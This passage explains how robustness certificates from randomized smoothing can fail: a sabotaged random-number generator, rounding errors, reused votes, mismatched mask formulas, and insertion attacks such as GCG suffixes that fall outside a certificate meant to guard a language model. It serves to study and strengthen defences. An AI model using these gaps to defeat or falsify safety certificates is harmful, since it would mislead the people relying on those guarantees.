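Dahiya and colleagues also showed that an attacker who controls the random number generator can falsify a certificate for smoothing with Gaussian noise. Replacing the noise with another distribution distorted the certified radius but was relatively easy to detect. They then altered one bit in every 64 inside PCG64, the default generator of the NumPy library. This made the measured robustness too high or too low by a factor of up to 81. The standard randomness tests from NIST, the US standards institute, did not detect the change when run with their default settings.

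Masks use random numbers to choose positions, so the sizes of these errors don't apply to them, but they have the same weakness. Suppose a faulty generator produces only five masks for the ten-word text, all equally often, and they keep words 1 and 5, 2 and 6, 3 and 7, 4 and 8, and 9 and 10. Four of the five vote A, so A's estimated share is 0.8 instead of 2/3. With 8,000 of 10,000 votes, the lower bound is 0.793 at α = 0.05. Subtracting 0.2 leaves 0.593, so the program certifies a label that one changed word can flip.

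Counting how often each pair of words appears reveals the fault. Each pair should appear about 222 times in 10,000 masks, but five pairs appear about 2,000 times each and the other 40 never appear. Counting single words would miss this, because every word appears in a fifth of the masks, as it should. For a digit with 45 kept pixels, each pixel should appear about 574 times in 10,000 masks, with a standard deviation of 23, and each pair of pixels about 32 times. These checks catch ordinary programming errors but can't rule out sabotage, since an attacker could design a generator to pass them.

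### Rounding errors

Computers store most numbers with limited precision, and researchers have used the resulting rounding errors to break other certificates. *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) reports attacks that succeeded against more than 50% of certificates for random linear classifiers, up to 23% for a linear classifier of handwritten digits, and up to 15% for a neural network. As a remedy, it proposes interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper limit for every computed number.

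Gaussian smoothing has the same weakness. Its proof assumes real numbers of unlimited precision, but a computer rounds the sum of pixel and noise. In *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, Voráček and Hein (2023) constructed an example with a certified radius of 1.26 and an adversarial input at a distance of 0.8, and used the effect to produce false certificates for CIFAR-10 images. For images whose pixels take a limited set of values, they give a sound method that runs at essentially the same speed and needs only a source of fair coin flips.

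Smoothing over masks mostly avoids the problem because it adds nothing to the kept values. The program copies those values exactly and replaces the others with a constant, so if two inputs agree on the kept features, their masked copies are identical bit for bit. Rounding inside the network may change an individual vote, but if the computation is deterministic, it changes that vote in the same way for both inputs.

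The number of masks can also cause a numerical error. An ImageNet photograph with 1,000 kept pixels has about 10^2128 masks, but an ordinary floating-point number can't exceed about 10^308. A program that computes both binomial coefficients as floating-point numbers therefore gets infinity divided by infinity, which it stores as "not a number". The condition p_A − Δ(r) ≤ 1/2 is then always false, so a loop that increases r until the condition holds never stops early and certifies every attack size it tries. The product formula for Δ(r) avoids this. One test of the code is whether Δ(1) equals k/d, which here is 1,000/50,176, or about 0.02.

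### One batch for two purposes

Some programs use the same votes to pick the leading label and to bound its share, although the bound assumes that the label was chosen beforehand. Cheng and colleagues' algorithm does this. The code has this error if the count it puts into the Clopper–Pearson formula is the largest of the counts it has just compared.

A simulation can show whether a program wrongly uses the same votes to choose the top class and to compute its lower bound. The simulation replaces the base classifier with a fair coin that votes A or B, runs the procedure 10,000 times at α = 0.05 with a large sample, and counts how often the reported lower bound exceeds 1/2. This should happen at most about 500 times with a correct program and about 1,000 times with one that reuses its votes.

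With two labels, this error at most doubles α, from 0.001 to 0.002 for Cheng and colleagues. Using α/2 in the formula corrects the bound without a new batch. With their 100,000 samples, this lowers the bound for a unanimous vote only from 0.99993 to 0.99992. The paper's use of the wrong condition is a much more serious error.

### Failures across a test set

The failure probability α applies to each input separately. With α = 0.05 and 10,000 test images, we can expect up to 500 of the lower bounds to be above the true share. Zeng and colleagues certified 1,000 texts at this α, so up to 50 of their bounds may be wrong for this reason alone. A bound that is too high does not always give a false certificate, because the error may be too small to cross a threshold.

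For all of a paper's certificates to hold simultaneously with 95% confidence, each input needs a smaller α. Dividing 0.05 among 10,000 images gives 0.000005 for each. For a digit with 9,800 of 10,000 votes, this reduces the lower bound only from 0.9775 to about 0.973, and the certified radius is still ten pixels.

In their abstract, Cheng and colleagues promise a "deterministic certificate of safety", but the radius comes from a random sample and the bound behind it can be wrong with probability α.

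### Masks and formula that don't match

Fixed-weight masks and independent masks have different hit probabilities. Using the independent-mask formula for fixed-weight masks is the dangerous mistake, because it can give too low a hit probability and certify a prediction that an attacker can change. Suppose masks keep two of ten words and the attacker changes three. Of the 45 possible fixed-weight masks, 24 keep at least one changed word, so the hit probability is 24/45, or 0.533. No certificate is possible, because the attacker can win even a unanimous vote by 24 to 21. The formula for independent masks gives 1 − 0.8³ = 0.488, which would wrongly certify the unanimous vote.

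The fixed-weight formula gives a safe value of Δ(r) for independent masks, because that value is never smaller than the one from the correct formula. The paper should state that the certificate then applies to the classifier that votes over independent masks, whose vote shares differ from those of the fixed-weight classifier.

Two tests check that the formula and the masks are the fixed-weight versions. First, Δ(r) must be exactly 1 when the attacker changes more features than a mask can hide. If a mask keeps two of ten words and the attacker changes nine, the formula for masking each word independently gives 0.87 instead. Second, every mask should contain exactly k ones. A program that draws positions with replacement fails this test because it sometimes picks the same position twice. With two draws from ten words, 10% of its masks keep only one word.

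### Insertions and deletions

Fixed-weight masks certify robustness to substitutions, which leave the length of the input unchanged. Cheng and colleagues allow the attacker to substitute, insert or delete tokens, but their proof compares the original and altered prompts position by position, so it covers only substitutions. This gap affects the attacks they test. The best known, GCG, inserts tokens at the end of a prompt.

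If an attacker inserts one word at the start of a ten-word text, every original word moves by one position, and the number of masks that keep two words rises from 45 to C(11,2) = 55. Ten of these masks keep the new word. The other 45 keep two original words, as before, but each masked copy is one position longer, so the base classifier may answer differently on all of them, and the proof guarantees none of the votes.

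If the base classifier received only the kept words in order, without any sign of the gaps, those 45 votes would stay the same. A would have at least 30 of the 55 votes and would still win. Methods that delete features instead of hiding them, such as *RS-Del*, use this idea. For strings added at the end, another remedy is to pad every prompt to a fixed length with tokens that the masks treat like any others. An added string then replaces padding and counts as a substitution, with r equal to its length.

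### A correct certificate on an attacked input

Even an error-free certificate may be weaker evidence of security than its name suggests. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that certified robustness does not yet imply that a model is secure. A certificate shows how far an input is from the nearest one with a different label, but not whether the label is right or whether someone has already attacked the input. Their example is a classifier that gives every input the same label with a vote share of 0.75, which certifies every input but is useless.

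For example, suppose an attacker replaces the praise in words 1 to 4 of the ten-word text with neutral words. All 45 masks then vote B, and B has a certificate against two further changes, although the original text had no certificate. Cullen and colleagues accept that attacked inputs may tend to have smaller radii, since they often lie close to a boundary between labels, but they call this a heuristic without theoretical backing.

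They also warn that a real attacker may make changes that a certificate doesn't cover. Rotating a digit slightly, for example, alters far more than eleven pixels, so a certificate from masks offers no protection against it. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model, because an attacker who can see the certified radius learns how large an attack must be.

Cullen and colleagues also consider the opposing view that a partial guarantee still improves security, and that the current users of these methods are specialists who understand the limits. They agree that a certificate can help, but reply that people who hear the word "guarantee" may neglect other protections, and that managers and customers who are not specialists will eventually rely on these systems too. They do not measure how often people neglect other protections, so that part of the argument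 is a prediction.

The technical part of the dispute depends on whether the defender knows a limit on the attack size. If an input has a certified radius of R, every input within R changes of it has the same label, including the unaltered original if the attacker changed at most R features. The certificate proves that no attack of that size changed the label, but it can't show whether an attack took place. In the ten-word example, B's certificate correctly rules out a successful attack of one or two words, but the attacker changed four.
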